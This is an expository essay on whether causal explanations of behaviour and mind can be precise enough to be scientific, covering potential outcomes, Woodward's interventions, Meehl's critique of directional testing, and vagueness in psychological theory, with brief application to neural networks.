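# Can causal descriptions of behaviour and mind be precise enough to be scientific explanations?

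## What does it mean to say that something caused a behaviour?

People explain what other people do, and increasingly what computer systems do, by naming causes. They might say that an office worker left early because she was tired, or that a model refused a request because it recognised that the request was harmful. A statement that one thing caused another is called a causal ascription. Rough causal ascriptions are good enough for everyday life, but scientists need to know what evidence would bear on them. Statisticians and social scientists have long argued about how much a causal ascription must specify before it is definitely true or false. Philosophers have argued about whether the mind can be explained that precisely at all, and researchers who study artificial neural networks have inherited both disputes. The tools common to these debates come mostly from statistics and the philosophy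 of causation, and the example of the tired office worker is enough to introduce them.

### One departure and departures in general

Philosophers distinguish claims about what caused a particular event, such as "She left early because she was tired", from claims about what causes events of a given kind, such as "Tiredness makes people leave early". They call the first singular (or token) causation and the second general (or type) causation. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives examples where only one of the two claims is true, so a singular claim is not merely an instance of a general one. If a golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole, hitting the tree caused that hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one. Conversely, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one and so nobody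 has died that way.

Tiredness might make people in general leave early, even if this woman left for some other reason. She might also have left because she was tired, even if tired people in her office usually stay late to catch up. Philosophers disagree about whether general causal claims or claims about particular cases are more basic, and some hold that neither is. On any of these views, establishing one kind of claim does not establish the other.

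### The comparison inside the claim

On the most common reading, "tiredness caused her to leave" means that she would have stayed if she had been rested. The claim compares what she did with what she would have done in circumstances that did not occur. A statement about what would have happened in such circumstances is called a counterfactual.

The comparison needs a second term, which everyday speech usually omits. The statistician Paul Holland insisted in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, even if the other is only the absence of the first. Her being tired could be compared with her being fully rested, slightly less tired, or wide awake and bored, and the effect may differ in each case. The choice of outcome matters too. Suppose she had a dentist's appointment at four and would have left early for it anyway, but tiredness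 made her leave at three. Her tiredness then affected when she left, but not whether she left early. Philosophers call this pattern preemption, because one cause acts before a backup can. It is a problem for any theory that defines a cause simply as something without which the effect would not have happened.

Statisticians write the comparison as a pair of potential outcomes. Let $Y(1)$ be 1 if a given worker would leave early when tired and 0 if she would stay, and let $Y(0)$ be defined the same way for when she is rested. The effect of tiredness on whether she leaves early is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. On any one afternoon she is either tired or rested, so nobody can observe both numbers. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

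He described two ways around it. One is to assume that the thing under study stays the same from one trial to the next. Someone who flicks a light switch assumes that the room would have stayed dark without the flick, because it was dark a moment ago. This assumption is usually reasonable, but no observation can prove it. The other way is to estimate the average of $Y(1) - Y(0)$ over a population, called the average causal effect, instead of the effect on each individual. The average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, so the average for "tired" can come from some people and the average for "rested" from others.

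### Sixty against thirty-five

Suppose a firm records 200 workers on one afternoon. Of the 100 tired workers, 60 leave early, compared with 35 of the 100 rested workers. Whether this gap of 25 percentage points is the average causal effect of tiredness depends on conditions that we cannot check from the counts alone. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review of the main formal frameworks, sets out these conditions for the general case.

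Consistency requires that a worker who is tired behaves as she would if something had made her tired. This assumes that "tired" names one condition and not a mixture, and it is hard to say whether tiredness from caring for a newborn and tiredness from running a marathon are the same cause. Workers must also not interfere with each other. If the rested ones must cover the phones once the tired ones have gone, one person's tiredness affects another's departure. There must be no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among workers with similar recorded characteristics, who is tired is unrelated to how each would behave when tired or when rested. Positivity requires that each group of similar workers has some chance of containing both tired and rested people, since otherwise there is nobody to compare.

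Confounding can do the most damage here. The following invented breakdown fits the firm's totals exactly.

| | Tired workers who left early | Rested workers who left early |
|---|---|---|
| With small children | 56 of 80 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Without small children | 4 of 20 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| All | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

Parents leave at the same rate whether tired or not, perhaps because the nursery closes at five, and so do the others. Parents are also much more often tired. If children are the only confounder, the average causal effect is the gap within each group, weighted by the group's share of the workforce:

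$$0.55 \times (0.70 - 0.70) + 0.45 \times (0.20 - 0.20) = 0$$

A firm that had never asked about children would still see the 25-point gap, and could not tell from its records that the gap might be misleading. Random assignment addresses this by using a coin toss to choose who gets a bad night, so that parents are about equally common in both groups.

### Seeing a value and setting it

A structural causal model describes the same situation as a set of equations, one for each variable, that state how the variable gets its value. Write $L$ for having small children, $A$ for being tired and $Y$ for leaving early. Then

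$$L := f_L(\varepsilon_L), \quad A := f_A(L, \varepsilon_A), \quad Y := f_Y(L, A, \varepsilon_Y)$$

where each $\varepsilon$ stands for everything the model leaves out. The sign $:=$ marks a direction. Having children influences tiredness in this model, and tiredness has no influence on having children.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation do($A=1$) means replacing the equation for $A$ with $A := 1$ and leaving the other equations alone. In the invented office, the probability of leaving early among workers whom the firm *sees* to be tired is 60 per cent. If the firm could *make* everybody tired, the probability would be $0.55 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.20$, or 47.5 per cent, and it would be the same if the firm could make everybody rested. The 60 per cent is higher because some of what makes workers tired in this office also makes them more likely to leave early.

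All this assumes that the other equations still hold after the change, a property called autonomy or modularity. Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail, for instance when giving a treatment changes how patients behave or how the outcome is measured. If workers learned that the firm was keeping them awake on purpose, they might leave in protest, and the old equation for leaving would no longer hold.

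Nor do correlations, even perfectly measured ones, always decide which model is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, written by the philosopher James Woodward, has an algebraic example that carries over to the office. Let $S$ be hours of sleep lost, $T$ tiredness and $H$ how early someone leaves. One model has

$$T = aS + U, \qquad H = bS + cT + V$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

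$$H = (b + ac)S + (cU + V)$$

Suppose a rival model keeps the equation for $T$ but uses this last line as its equation for $H$. The two models imply the same correlations among the three measured quantities. But the first implies that relieving someone's tiredness without restoring the lost sleep would change when she leaves, while the rival implies that it would not. A person who says "it was the tiredness" is therefore favouring the first model, perhaps without realising it.

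### Causes as handles

Woodward's own account of causation starts from that difference. He holds that if $X$ causes $Y$, then changing $X$ in the right way is a means of changing $Y$. The right way is difficult to specify because an action that changes $X$ may also affect $Y$ by another route. For example, patients who are given a useless pill may recover because being treated cheered them up, in which case the doctor's action caused the recovery but the drug did not.

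An intervention, in Woodward's sense, is a change to $X$ that meets four requirements. It alone determines the value of $X$, so the usual causes of $X$ no longer affect it. It does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$. It is not caused by something that affects $Y$ by such a route. And it leaves the other causes of $Y$ unchanged, except those on the path through $X$. A manager who tests the effect of tiredness by handing out sedatives breaks the second requirement if the pills also cause nausea and people go home sick. She breaks the third if she chooses people for the sedatives because they are parents, and being a parent affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses tiredness.

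These requirements use the word "cause", so they cannot define causation in terms of something simpler. Woodward concedes this but denies that the account is viciously circular. To check whether something counts as an intervention on tiredness, we need to know a good deal about what else it affects, but we don't already need to know whether tiredness affects leaving. The account also doesn't require that humans be able to carry out the intervention. Nobody can move the moon, but the claim that its gravity causes the tides is still meaningful, because it is a claim about what would happen to the tides if the moon's pull changed in a suitable way.

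A relation can meet this minimal definition in one office in November and nowhere else. Woodward, in *Reflections on Some Strategies for Causal Inference in Psychiatry*, therefore adds stability, the extent to which a causal relation keeps holding as circumstances and populations change. For example, smoking causes lung cancer among people with very different diets and lives, though not in every smoker. Stability comes in degrees, and a causal claim is more precise when it states the range of circumstances and populations in which the relation holds. Whether that range must be unlimited, as with a strict law of nature, is a separate dispute.

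### Back to the one worker

Suppose that all the conditions hold, that no hidden difference separates the groups, and that tiredness raises the rate of early leaving from 35 to 60 per cent. If one of the tired workers went home early, did she leave *because* she was tired?

This is a different question from the one we can answer with the firm's figures. Murtas, Dawid and Musio (2017), in *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, distinguish the effects of applied causes from the causes of observed effects. An example that Wang and colleagues take from an earlier textbook shows how much the two can differ. Someone offers you 10,000 dollars for calling a coin toss correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads is no better or worse than calling tails as a policy, but on this toss it cost you 10,000 dollars.

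Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out what group data can establish about a single case. Their probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. In the office example, their formula puts it between 42 and 100 per cent. Of the 100 tired workers, 60 left. Judging by the rested group, 35 of the 100 would have left if rested, but we can't tell which 35. If they were all among the 60 who left, tiredness made the difference for the other 25, which is 42 per cent of the 60. If they were all among the 40 who stayed, as people who leave when rested but doze at their desks when tired, then tiredness made the difference for all 60 who left.

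Data on more workers would not narrow that range. If we also assume that tiredness never keeps anyone at work who would otherwise have left, the answer is exactly 42 per cent. That assumption may be plausible, but the counts do not show that it is true. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) concludes more generally that even the best possible data on the effects of causes leave uncertainty about the single case. This uncertainty affects everyday explanations such as "she left because she was tired", which are claims about single cases.

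In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question asked. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that every quantitative study should state its estimand independently of any statistical model. The average effect on all workers is one estand, the average effect on those who were actually tired is another, and the probability that tiredness was necessary for this woman's departure is a third. To identify an estimand is to show that the evidence and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. In the unconfounded office, the average effect is identified at 25 points, but the probability of necessity is not identified.

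### Where a causal claim can be imprecise

A causal claim can be imprecise because its variables are not clearly defined. In "she stopped work early because she was tired", "tired" may mean short of sleep, physically worn out or fed up, and "early" may mean before five or before the work is done. Until these meanings are fixed, two people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the claim is true.

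A causal claim can also be vague about the relation between cause and effect. "Tiredness affects leaving" does not specify the effect's direction, size or scope, and sometimes an effect has no single direction. Birth control pills can promote thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. If these two effects are equally strong, they cancel out. "The pill causes thrombosis" is then true of the direct path but false of the total effect, and the sentence alone leaves it unclear which the speaker means.

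The claim may instead be exact while the evidence leaves a range of possible answers, as it does for the one worker. In that case we need better evidence or a defensible assumption, because rewording the claim would not narrow the range.

This report calls a claim vague if it does not settle which observations would count for or against it. "Tiredness plays a part in how people behave at work" is vague, since it is hard to imagine an office record that would count against it. A claim can be general, abstract, probabilistic or false without being vague. "Tired workers in this firm leave before five more often than rested ones" is general, but anyone with the records can check it. The temperature of a gas is abstract because it leaves out what each molecule is doing, yet a thermometer can measure it to a fraction of a degree. "Tiredness raises the chance of leaving by 25 points" is probabilistic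 and doesn't predict what any one worker will do, but it would be strong evidence against the claim if nearly the same proportion of tired and rested workers left early in a large, well-run experiment. "Tiredness triples the rate of early leaving" is false on the firm's figures, and they can show this only because the claim is definite enough to test.

### Neural networks

All of this applies to a machine as much as to an office worker, provided one knows what the machine is. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a sentence enters as a list of numbers. The program multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. It repeats operations like these through many layers until it produces an output, which in a language model is a probability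 for each possible next fragment of text. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Programmers write the code for these steps, but they do not choose the weights. A training procedure typically starts with random weights, measures how far the outputs are from the desired result on an enormous number of examples, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Networks "learn" in this sense, so nobody wrote down how the finished program distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one.

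A network is easier to study than a tired worker in one respect, because an engineer can run it twice on the same input, hold any randomness fixed, and change a single activation the second time. The engineer then observes both potential outcomes, which Holland's problem rules out for people. But the activations aren't labelled, so before anyone can test whether the model refused *because it recognised a harmful request*, someone has to specify which activations, in what combination, amount to recognising one.

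## Is a vague causal claim a theory, or even a testable hypothesis?

A vague claim such as "Tiredness plays a part in how people behave at work" can't be tested, which is the argument against calling it a hypothesis. To test a claim, we need some possible outcome that would be surprising if the claim were true, and this claim makes no outcome surprising. No office record would count against it, and none can count in its favour, because the opposite record would have fitted it equally well.

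The argument is hard to fault, but it leaves open how many causal claims in psychology are vague in this sense, and whether a vague claim can still be useful. It also treats testability as all or nothing, when in practice some claims rule out far more than others.

### Forbidden outcomes

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version of the argument. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he wrote that a good scientific theory forbids certain things from happening, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. He had seen the opposite in Vienna, where the psychologist Alfred Adler explained a great deal of behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives up his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove to himself that he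 dared to commit a crime, while the second needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue. Adler's admirers counted every such case as a confirmation, but Popper thought the theory was flawed because it could explain both men so easily. He contrasted it with Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted that the sun would bend starlight by a definite amount. Astronomers' observations during the solar eclipse of 1919 could have shown that prediction to be false.

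Taken literally, Popper's rule is too strict for claims about probabilities, which make some results very unlikely but rule out none. Researchers deal with this by deciding in advance how unlikely a result has to be before they count it against the claim. The argument against vague claims still holds, because a vague claim doesn't make any result more or less likely.

Theories also seldom rule out anything on their own. The psychologist Paul Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, wrote the logic of a prediction as

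$$(T \land A \land C) \Rightarrow O$$

where $T$ is the theory, $A$ the auxiliary assumptions, $C$ the conditions of the experiment and $O$ the predicted observation. He imagined a psychologist who wants to know whether social fear affects visual perception. The psychologist picks out shy teenage boys with a questionnaire, and tries to frighten them by having an attractive research assistant treat them with a mixture of flirtation and hostility. Suppose their perception doesn't change. The theory may be false, but perhaps the questionnaire doesn't measure shyness, or such assistants don't frighten shy boys, or this one didn't follow her instructions.

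Meehl thought the problem worse for psychologists than for physicists. The theory of how a particle accelerator works is largely the same physics that researchers use the accelerator to study, whereas a theory of social fear doesn't help decide whether a questionnaire measures shyness. A psychologist whose prediction fails can therefore usually blame the questionnaire. A success is more informative, provided the prediction would be hard to get right by accident. If $T$ and $A$ together imply a particular number and that number is right, it would be a strange coincidence if both were wrong and their errors cancelled. But if the psychologist predicted only that one group would score higher than the other, the prediction could easily be right even if both $T$ and $A$ were wrong.

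### What a correct prediction is worth

Meehl illustrated the difference with an imaginary theory of the weather. If he predicts from his theory that it will rain some time next April, and it does, nobody will be impressed. If he predicts rain on exactly seven days and it rains on seven, people may put it down to luck. If he names the seven days correctly, they will start to take an interest. If he also gets the inches of rain roughly right for each day, they will think the theory must have a lot of merit.

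Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this. Write $T$ for the theory and $E$ for the result. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(\text{not } T \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid \text{not } T)}$$

The left-hand side is the odds on the theory after the result, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the probability of the result if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false.

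Suppose that a theory predicts only the direction of a difference, and that false theories get the direction right half the time. The probability of success is at most 1 if the theory is true and 0.5 if it is false, so a success at most doubles the odds that the theory is true. Someone who gave the theory a 10 per cent chance beforehand (odds of 1 to 9) should now give it at most 18 per cent. Suppose instead that the theory predicts a one-point window within a range of 20 percentage points, and that the result is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range if the theory is false. A false theory will then succeed one time in 20, so a success can multiply the odds by as much as 20 and raise the same person's estimate from 10 per cent to 69. For a vague claim, any result is as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so no result changes the odds.

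These are upper limits. The factor of 20 assumes that, if the theory is true, the measured result will nearly always fall within the predicted range, which requires very accurate measurement. In an office where about a third of rested workers leave early, a firm would need more than 70,000 workers in each group for the measured effect of tiredness to fall within half a percentage point of the true effect 95 times in 100. A correct prediction also supports the theory less if people already expected a similar result for other reasons.

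Several weak successes can add up. Five independent directional successes could multiply the odds by 32, which is more than one hit in the narrow window. But successes in psychology are often not independent, since the same background difference between two groups can produce all of them. Reviewers also have to count the failures properly. Meehl complained of review articles that tally significant results for and against a theory, find seven for and three against, and conclude that the theory is doing rather well. Consider a theory that would get the direction right nine times in ten if it were true. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5 and each failure by 0.1/0.5, so seven successes and three failures give

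$$1.8^7 \times 0.2^3 \approx 0.49$$

The record that looks mildly favourable has cut the odds in half.

### Why a bigger study can be an easier test

Directional predictions also lead to a paradox, which Meehl (1967) described in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*. Psychologists usually test these predictions with a significance test, in which they calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. By convention, they call the difference significant if this would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. A larger or more careful study can detect smaller differences. In physics, such improvements make a study a harder test of a theory, but Meehl argued that in much of psychology they make it an easier one.

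His main premise is that the real difference between two groups of people is almost never exactly zero. He argued that even seemingly unrelated things, such as the speed at which schoolchildren name colours and their fathers' religion, are bound to be slightly related, because religion goes with social class, and class goes with vocabulary and eagerness to please a teacher. He and his colleague David Lykken analysed 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, club membership and interest in woodworking, in data on more than 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota. They found statistically significant relationships in 91 per cent of the pairs of variables.

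Meehl then imagined two urns, one full of psychological theories and the other full of experiments. Someone draws a theory and an experiment at random and arbitrarily declares that the theory predicts a higher score in the experimental group. If the two groups always differ somewhat, and the experiment is sensitive enough to detect the difference, the prediction will come true half the time. More sensitive experiments therefore raise the success rate of worthless theories towards one half.

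In physics the theory usually predicts a value, and researchers check whether the measurement differs from it. As Meehl (1990) later noted, a significant difference counts against a strong theory but in favour of a weak one. To compare the two cases, suppose that every true difference between groups is a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), equally often in each direction. A worthless theory guesses the direction at random. A second theory predicts an exact value for the difference but is wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation.

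| People in each group | Worthless directional theory passes | Wrong numerical theory passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 92% |
| 500 | 18% | 65% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 0.1% |

This doesn't mean that psychologists should run small studies, because true theories also pass more often as the sample grows. How much a success changes the odds that a theory is true depends on the ratio of the pass rate for true theories to the pass rate for false ones. If the theory, when true, also produces a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, a success roughly doubles the odds at every sample size. If it produces a difference of half a standard deviation, a success multiplies the odds by about 18 with 50 people in each group, by 6 with 500 and by only 2 with 5,000. The large study did measure the size of the difference, but the directional test discards that measurement, which could have been used to test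 a theory that predicted the size.

How widely the paradox applies depends on the premise that real differences are never zero. Meehl admitted that this premise is less convincing when researchers assign people to groups at random, since only the treatment and chance can then make the groups differ. He still believed it, because he thought almost anything one does to people slightly changes their attention or arousal. He was confident that a large enough study would find a difference in how fast hungry and well-fed people name colours. If some treatments do nothing, worthless theories about them will pass far less than half the time, and a success is stronger evidence for a theory. The philosopher Herbert Keuth went further and claimed that one of Meehl's central contentions had no foundation, but Swoyer and Monson (1975) replied that Keuth's criticisms fail.

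Meehl exempted cases like that of a farmer who wants to know whether potash increases the yield of corn. The farmer can spread potash on some plots, chosen at random, and compare the harvests. If the treated plots yield more, almost the only conclusion left is that the potash caused the increase. The causal claim and the statistical result have almost the same content. By the same reasoning, a randomised experiment could give good evidence that lost sleep makes workers in a particular firm leave earlier, even if nobody predicted how much earlier. It would give much weaker evidence for a theory about *why* lost sleep has this effect, because many rival theories predict an effect in the same direction.

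Readers have been slow to grasp this point. In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the writer admits missing it on earlier readings, although Meehl italicized it in his first paragraph.

### Labels that fit opposite results

Meehl's worthless theories at least predict a direction, so their predictions sometimes fail. *Surrogates for Theory*, by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer for the Association for Psychological Science, describes explanations that do not predict even that much. The simplest kind is a single broad noun, such as "representativeness", which psychologists have used to explain two opposite expectations. After a run of reds at roulette, many people think red is less likely on the next spin (the gambler's fallacy). After a basketball player has scored several times in a row, many people think another score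 is more likely (the hot-hand fallacy). In the first case, "representativeness" means that people expect the whole series to resemble the random process behind it. In the second, it means that they expect the next outcome to resemble the series so far.

One theory could explain both beliefs if it specified beforehand what distinguishes a roulette wheel from a basketball player, and then predicted what people would expect of a third thing, such as a fund manager. The label alone doesn't let us make that prediction. Researchers can also test such labels by defining them precisely. Psychologists use "availability" to explain why people misjudge how common things are, but the word sometimes means how many examples come to mind and sometimes how easily they come. Gigerenzer reports that when researchers measured both, the two differed, and neither matched the frequency judgments that availability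 was supposed to explain.

Other explanations that Gigerenzer collects repeat the observation in different words. Molière made fun of doctors who explained why opium puts people to sleep by saying that it has a dormitive power. Gigerenzer puts "inequality aversion" in the same class when researchers use it to explain why people in experiments divide money equally. That may be a little harsh, because someone who measured a person's aversion to inequality in one game and used it to predict her choices in another would be making a claim that could turn out false. But if the only evidence of the aversion is the equal division, the explanation adds nothing to the observation.

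A whole sentence can have the same fault. *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences* (Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Smaldino, 2023) examines a prominent journal article's hypothesis that groups produce better results if their members stand out as individuals than if they blend into the group. That article discusses relay teams, families, universities, armies and governments, but it is unclear whether the hypothesis covers all groups or only some, or what counts as a better result. A company might raise its profits while its employees become miserable and leave. Until someone decides whether that result is better or worse, the company's records can't support or contradict the hypothesis.

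In *Why most psychological research findings are not even wrong*, the psychologist Anne Scheel (2022) concludes that most claims in the psychology literature are too underspecified for anyone to evaluate. She points out that researchers who tried to measure the replication crisis had great difficulty working out what the articles claimed and how the evidence was supposed to bear on it. Psychologists usually describe the crisis as the discovery that a worrying number of published findings are false, which Scheel considers too generous.

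There is some direct evidence that scientists can read one question in different ways without noticing. In one project, 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and their answers varied widely. Frankenhuis and colleagues cite a reanalysis which suggests that the teams had answered different versions of an underspecified question. One such case can't show that Scheel is right to say "most", and that would be hard to show because psychologists have no agreed measure of vagueness. Frankenhuis and colleagues suggest measuring it by counting the different ways researchers interpret the same claim.

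### Counting theories in one journal

*A decade of theory as reflected in Psychological Science (2009–2019)* (McPhetres, Albayrak-Aydemir and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 2,225 articles from a leading journal that lists theoretical significance among its main criteria for publication, and found 359 theories mentioned by name. Most appeared in only one article each, and the most popular, signal detection theory, appeared in 27.

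The researchers then looked closely at the 1,605 articles that contained the word "theory" or "theories". About a third of these named a specific theory, and 15.33 per cent explicitly claimed to test a prediction derived from one. That is 246 articles, or about 11 per cent of the whole set. (People sometimes quote the 15 per cent as a share of everything that the journal published, which it isn't.)

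The count covers only one journal, which limited articles to 2,000 words and so may have discouraged discussion of theory. Pairs of coders agreed only 74 per cent of the time on whether an article claimed to test a theory's prediction, and their agreement was weak after allowing for chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect). McPhetres and colleagues attribute this partly to the articles, which often leave it unclear whether a theory guided the research or was only mentioned. More importantly, researchers can test a precise hypothesis without naming any theory, as the farmer with the potash does, and they can name a theory that is very vague. The count suggests that findings in this journal seldom build on a shared theory, but it doesn't measure how many of the journal's claims are testable.

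Haeffel (2022) reports in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* that nearly all published studies in psychology confirm their initial hypothesis, though only about half of the findings hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Meehl's worthless theories would succeed at most half the time, so directional testing alone can't produce such a high rate of confirmation. Haeffel attributes the rate to selective publication and to practices such as writing the hypothesis after seeing the results. Vague wording would also contribute, since a researcher can more easily present an unexpected result as the expected one if the hypothesis could be read in several ways.

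*The state and status of theory in psychological science*, a preprint, reports that most theories are still verbal and underspecified, that hypotheses rarely follow from them, and that findings seldom constrain them. Oude Maatman, in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, argues that underdetermination is a deeper problem than imprecision, meaning that the available data fit too many theories at once. Even a precise theory can have rivals that predict the same results.

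### Ideas that are not ready for a test

Researchers who have just come across a phenomenon can't be expected to have exact concepts for it. Frankenhuis and colleagues accept this and think loose ideas may even help early on, because scientists will interpret them differently and so explore more possibilities. Scheel agrees that rough measures and fuzzy inferences are a normal starting point. In the Stanford Psychology Podcast episode *Anne Scheel*, she argued that psychologists should spend more time on work that isn't meant to confirm anything, so that they have what they need to make later tests informative.

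Whether a vague idea can be tested also depends on what it is vague about. For decades biologists didn't know what genes were made of, but they could predict that crossing certain peas would give about three round seeds to every wrinkled one. Meehl recalls that in the early days of quantum theory, physicists had a law relating the energy of radiation to its wavelength through an unknown function. They couldn't write down the curve, but they correctly predicted that measurements taken at different temperatures would all fall on the same one. Similarly, a psychologist who can't predict the size of an effect may be able to predict the order of four groups, which a random guess would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting right.

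The philosopher Carl Hempel called unfinished explanations like these "explanation sketches". *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942) argues that a full explanation states particular conditions and general laws from which the event follows. For a car radiator that cracks on a cold night, the conditions include the water in the radiator, the tightly closed cap and the fall in temperature, and the laws describe how water behaves when it freezes. Historians hardly ever provide this much. When they write that farmers left the Dust Bowl for California because drought had made their lives precarious, they rely on some generalisation about people moving to where they expect to live better, but it would be hard to make that generalisation both exact and true.

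Hempel called this kind of vague claim an explanation sketch, which roughly indicates the relevant laws and conditions but still has to be filled out by research. He thought a sketch was scientifically acceptable if it suggested where to look and if what researchers found there could support or undermine it. He rejected explanations that appeal to, say, the historical destiny of a race, because no research could fill them out. "She left because she was tired" is an acceptable sketch by this standard, since researchers could check how she slept, what she does after other bad nights, and whether she had another reason to go.

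Sketches need some limit, or people could forever excuse any idea as unfinished. Meehl proposed a related limit for theories that have already failed a test. According to *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), a summary of his 1990 paper of the same name, a theory is worth adjusting to save it if it has made precise and unexpected predictions, and if the adjustments leave its core unchanged. By this standard, there is little reason to save a theory that has predicted only the direction of effects.

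### Who benefits from ambiguity

Frankenhuis and colleagues doubt that psychologists will routinely clear up their ambiguities, because researchers can benefit from them. They call the self-interested use of ambiguity strategic ambiguity, and describe two ways it makes evidence look better than it is. In theory stretching, a researcher gets a result outside the original claim and reads the claim more broadly to include it. In post-hoc precision, the researcher reads the claim more narrowly. Suppose a researcher claims that people act more impulsively in neighbourhoods where resources are variable, but finds this only where resources rise and fall over time, not where one block is always richer than the next. If the researcher then writes as if "variable" had always meant "variable over time", a claim that was half wrong appears to have been right.

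Both moves are harmless when researchers make them openly, since people learn by revising claims in light of evidence. They become a problem when readers can't tell that the claim has changed. Researchers can prevent this by committing in advance to which results would count against the claim, because the earlier wording is then on record.

Ambiguity can spread without anyone being dishonest. A vague theory can seem to fit many findings and so attract citations, which benefit journals and universities as well as the author. Precise authors give reviewers more to criticise. If they state every assumption, reviewers will hold the unrealistic ones against them, even though a vaguer author may be making the same assumptions without stating them. It is not yet known how strong these incentives are, and Frankenhuis and colleagues call for surveys and studies of grant panels to find out.

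### Concepts with blurred edges

In *Approaching Psychology's Current Crises by Exploring the Vagueness of Psychological Concepts*, Hutmacher and Franz (2023) argue that most psychological concepts are vague by nature, so psychologists can't get rid of the vagueness by trying harder. Their main example is stress. Decades of research have not produced an agreed definition, and researchers apply the word to cells, laboratory rats, schoolchildren and office workers. Hutmacher and Franz hold that no finite list of conditions will ever settle what counts as stress.

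One reason they give is that people take up psychological concepts and change their behaviour accordingly, which changes what researchers find. Once people accept "I'm stressed" as an excuse for skipping a child's bedtime story, being stressed includes something it didn't include before. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. Another reason is that psychologists can't escape ordinary language by defining a technical term. If technical stress has nothing to do with what everybody else calls stress, it is unclear why they use the word. If it covers one part of ordinary stress, it doesn't replace the ordinary concept, and they need ordinary words to explain which part they mean.

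Much of this seems right, but it doesn't show that claims using vague concepts can't be tested. "Tall" has no sharp boundary, yet anyone with a tape measure can test whether tall parents tend to have tall children. A test needs an agreed way of deciding which cases count. Hutmacher and Franz don't object to defining precisely how a concept is used in one investigation. If researchers give people a defined task and predict a rise in a particular hormone, that prediction can fail even if philosophers never agree on what stress is.

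Their argument has more force against the broader conclusions researchers draw. The study supports a claim about that task and that hormone, but researchers need a further argument to make it a claim about stress, let alone stress in another country or century. Frankenhuis and colleagues accept that psychologists may never agree on how to measure mental states as physicists agree on how to measure mass. They ask only that researchers define their terms, describe how the terms relate, state where the theory applies, and be open about whatever remains unclear. Hutmacher and Franz's case for vague concepts does not justify changing the meaning of a word between the prediction and the result.

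### Slogans, sketches and hypotheses

A claim can fall short of being a hypothesis in different ways. "Tiredness plays a part in how people behave at work" is a slogan, because it is consistent with tired workers staying late and with their leaving early.

"Lost sleep makes it harder to keep going with dull work, so tired people leave earlier" is a sketch. It names a cause, a mechanism and the direction of the effect. It also implies that lost sleep should affect people with interesting jobs less, which we could check. But it doesn't specify how much sleep, how dull the work or how much earlier, so its supporters could explain a disappointing result by saying the work wasn't dull enough.

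This claim is a hypothesis: "If this firm picks half of its 4,000 workers at random to sleep five hours instead of eight, those workers will be 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than the rest to leave before five o'clock the next day." It may well be wrong, and someone who had never heard of the sketch could test it.

None of the three sentences is much of a theory. A theory would have to imply several such hypotheses, for different jobs and different amounts of sleep, firmly enough that its supporters couldn't disown the ones that failed. If the difference in the firm turned out to be two points, the hypothesis would be false, but the slogan would be unaffected. The sketch might still be worth keeping if its supporters could explain the small effect in a way that committed them to a new prediction, perhaps that the effect would be larger in the firm's call centre than in its design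 studio.

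## Does a science of mind need strict causal laws?

By the standard that Hempel applied to the cracked radiator, hardly any explanation of human behaviour is complete. In 1948 he and the philosopher Paul Oppenheim stated that standard formally, as a deductive argument. Laws $L_1, \dots, L_m$ and conditions $C_1, \dots, C_n$ explain an event $E$ if

$$L_1, \dots, L_m,\; C_1, \dots, C_n \vdash E$$

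where the sign $\vdash$ means that the premises on the left entail the conclusion on the right, and where the deduction needs at least one of the laws. Philosophers call this the covering-law model. Hempel later added a version for laws that make the event only highly probable.

To explain in this way why the office worker left at three, we might say that she wanted to be at home and believed that leaving would get her there. We then need a law that connects wants and beliefs to actions. The most obvious one, that people do whatever they believe will get them what they want, is false, because plenty of people at work would rather be at home but stay. We could add "unless they want something else more", but a person might still forget the time, lose her nerve or find the door locked. Nobody has found a complete list of exceptions, so if explanations need laws without exceptions, psychology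 can offer only sketches of explanations.

One response is that explanations by reasons were never meant to be causal, in which case the missing laws are no loss.

### Reasons and causes

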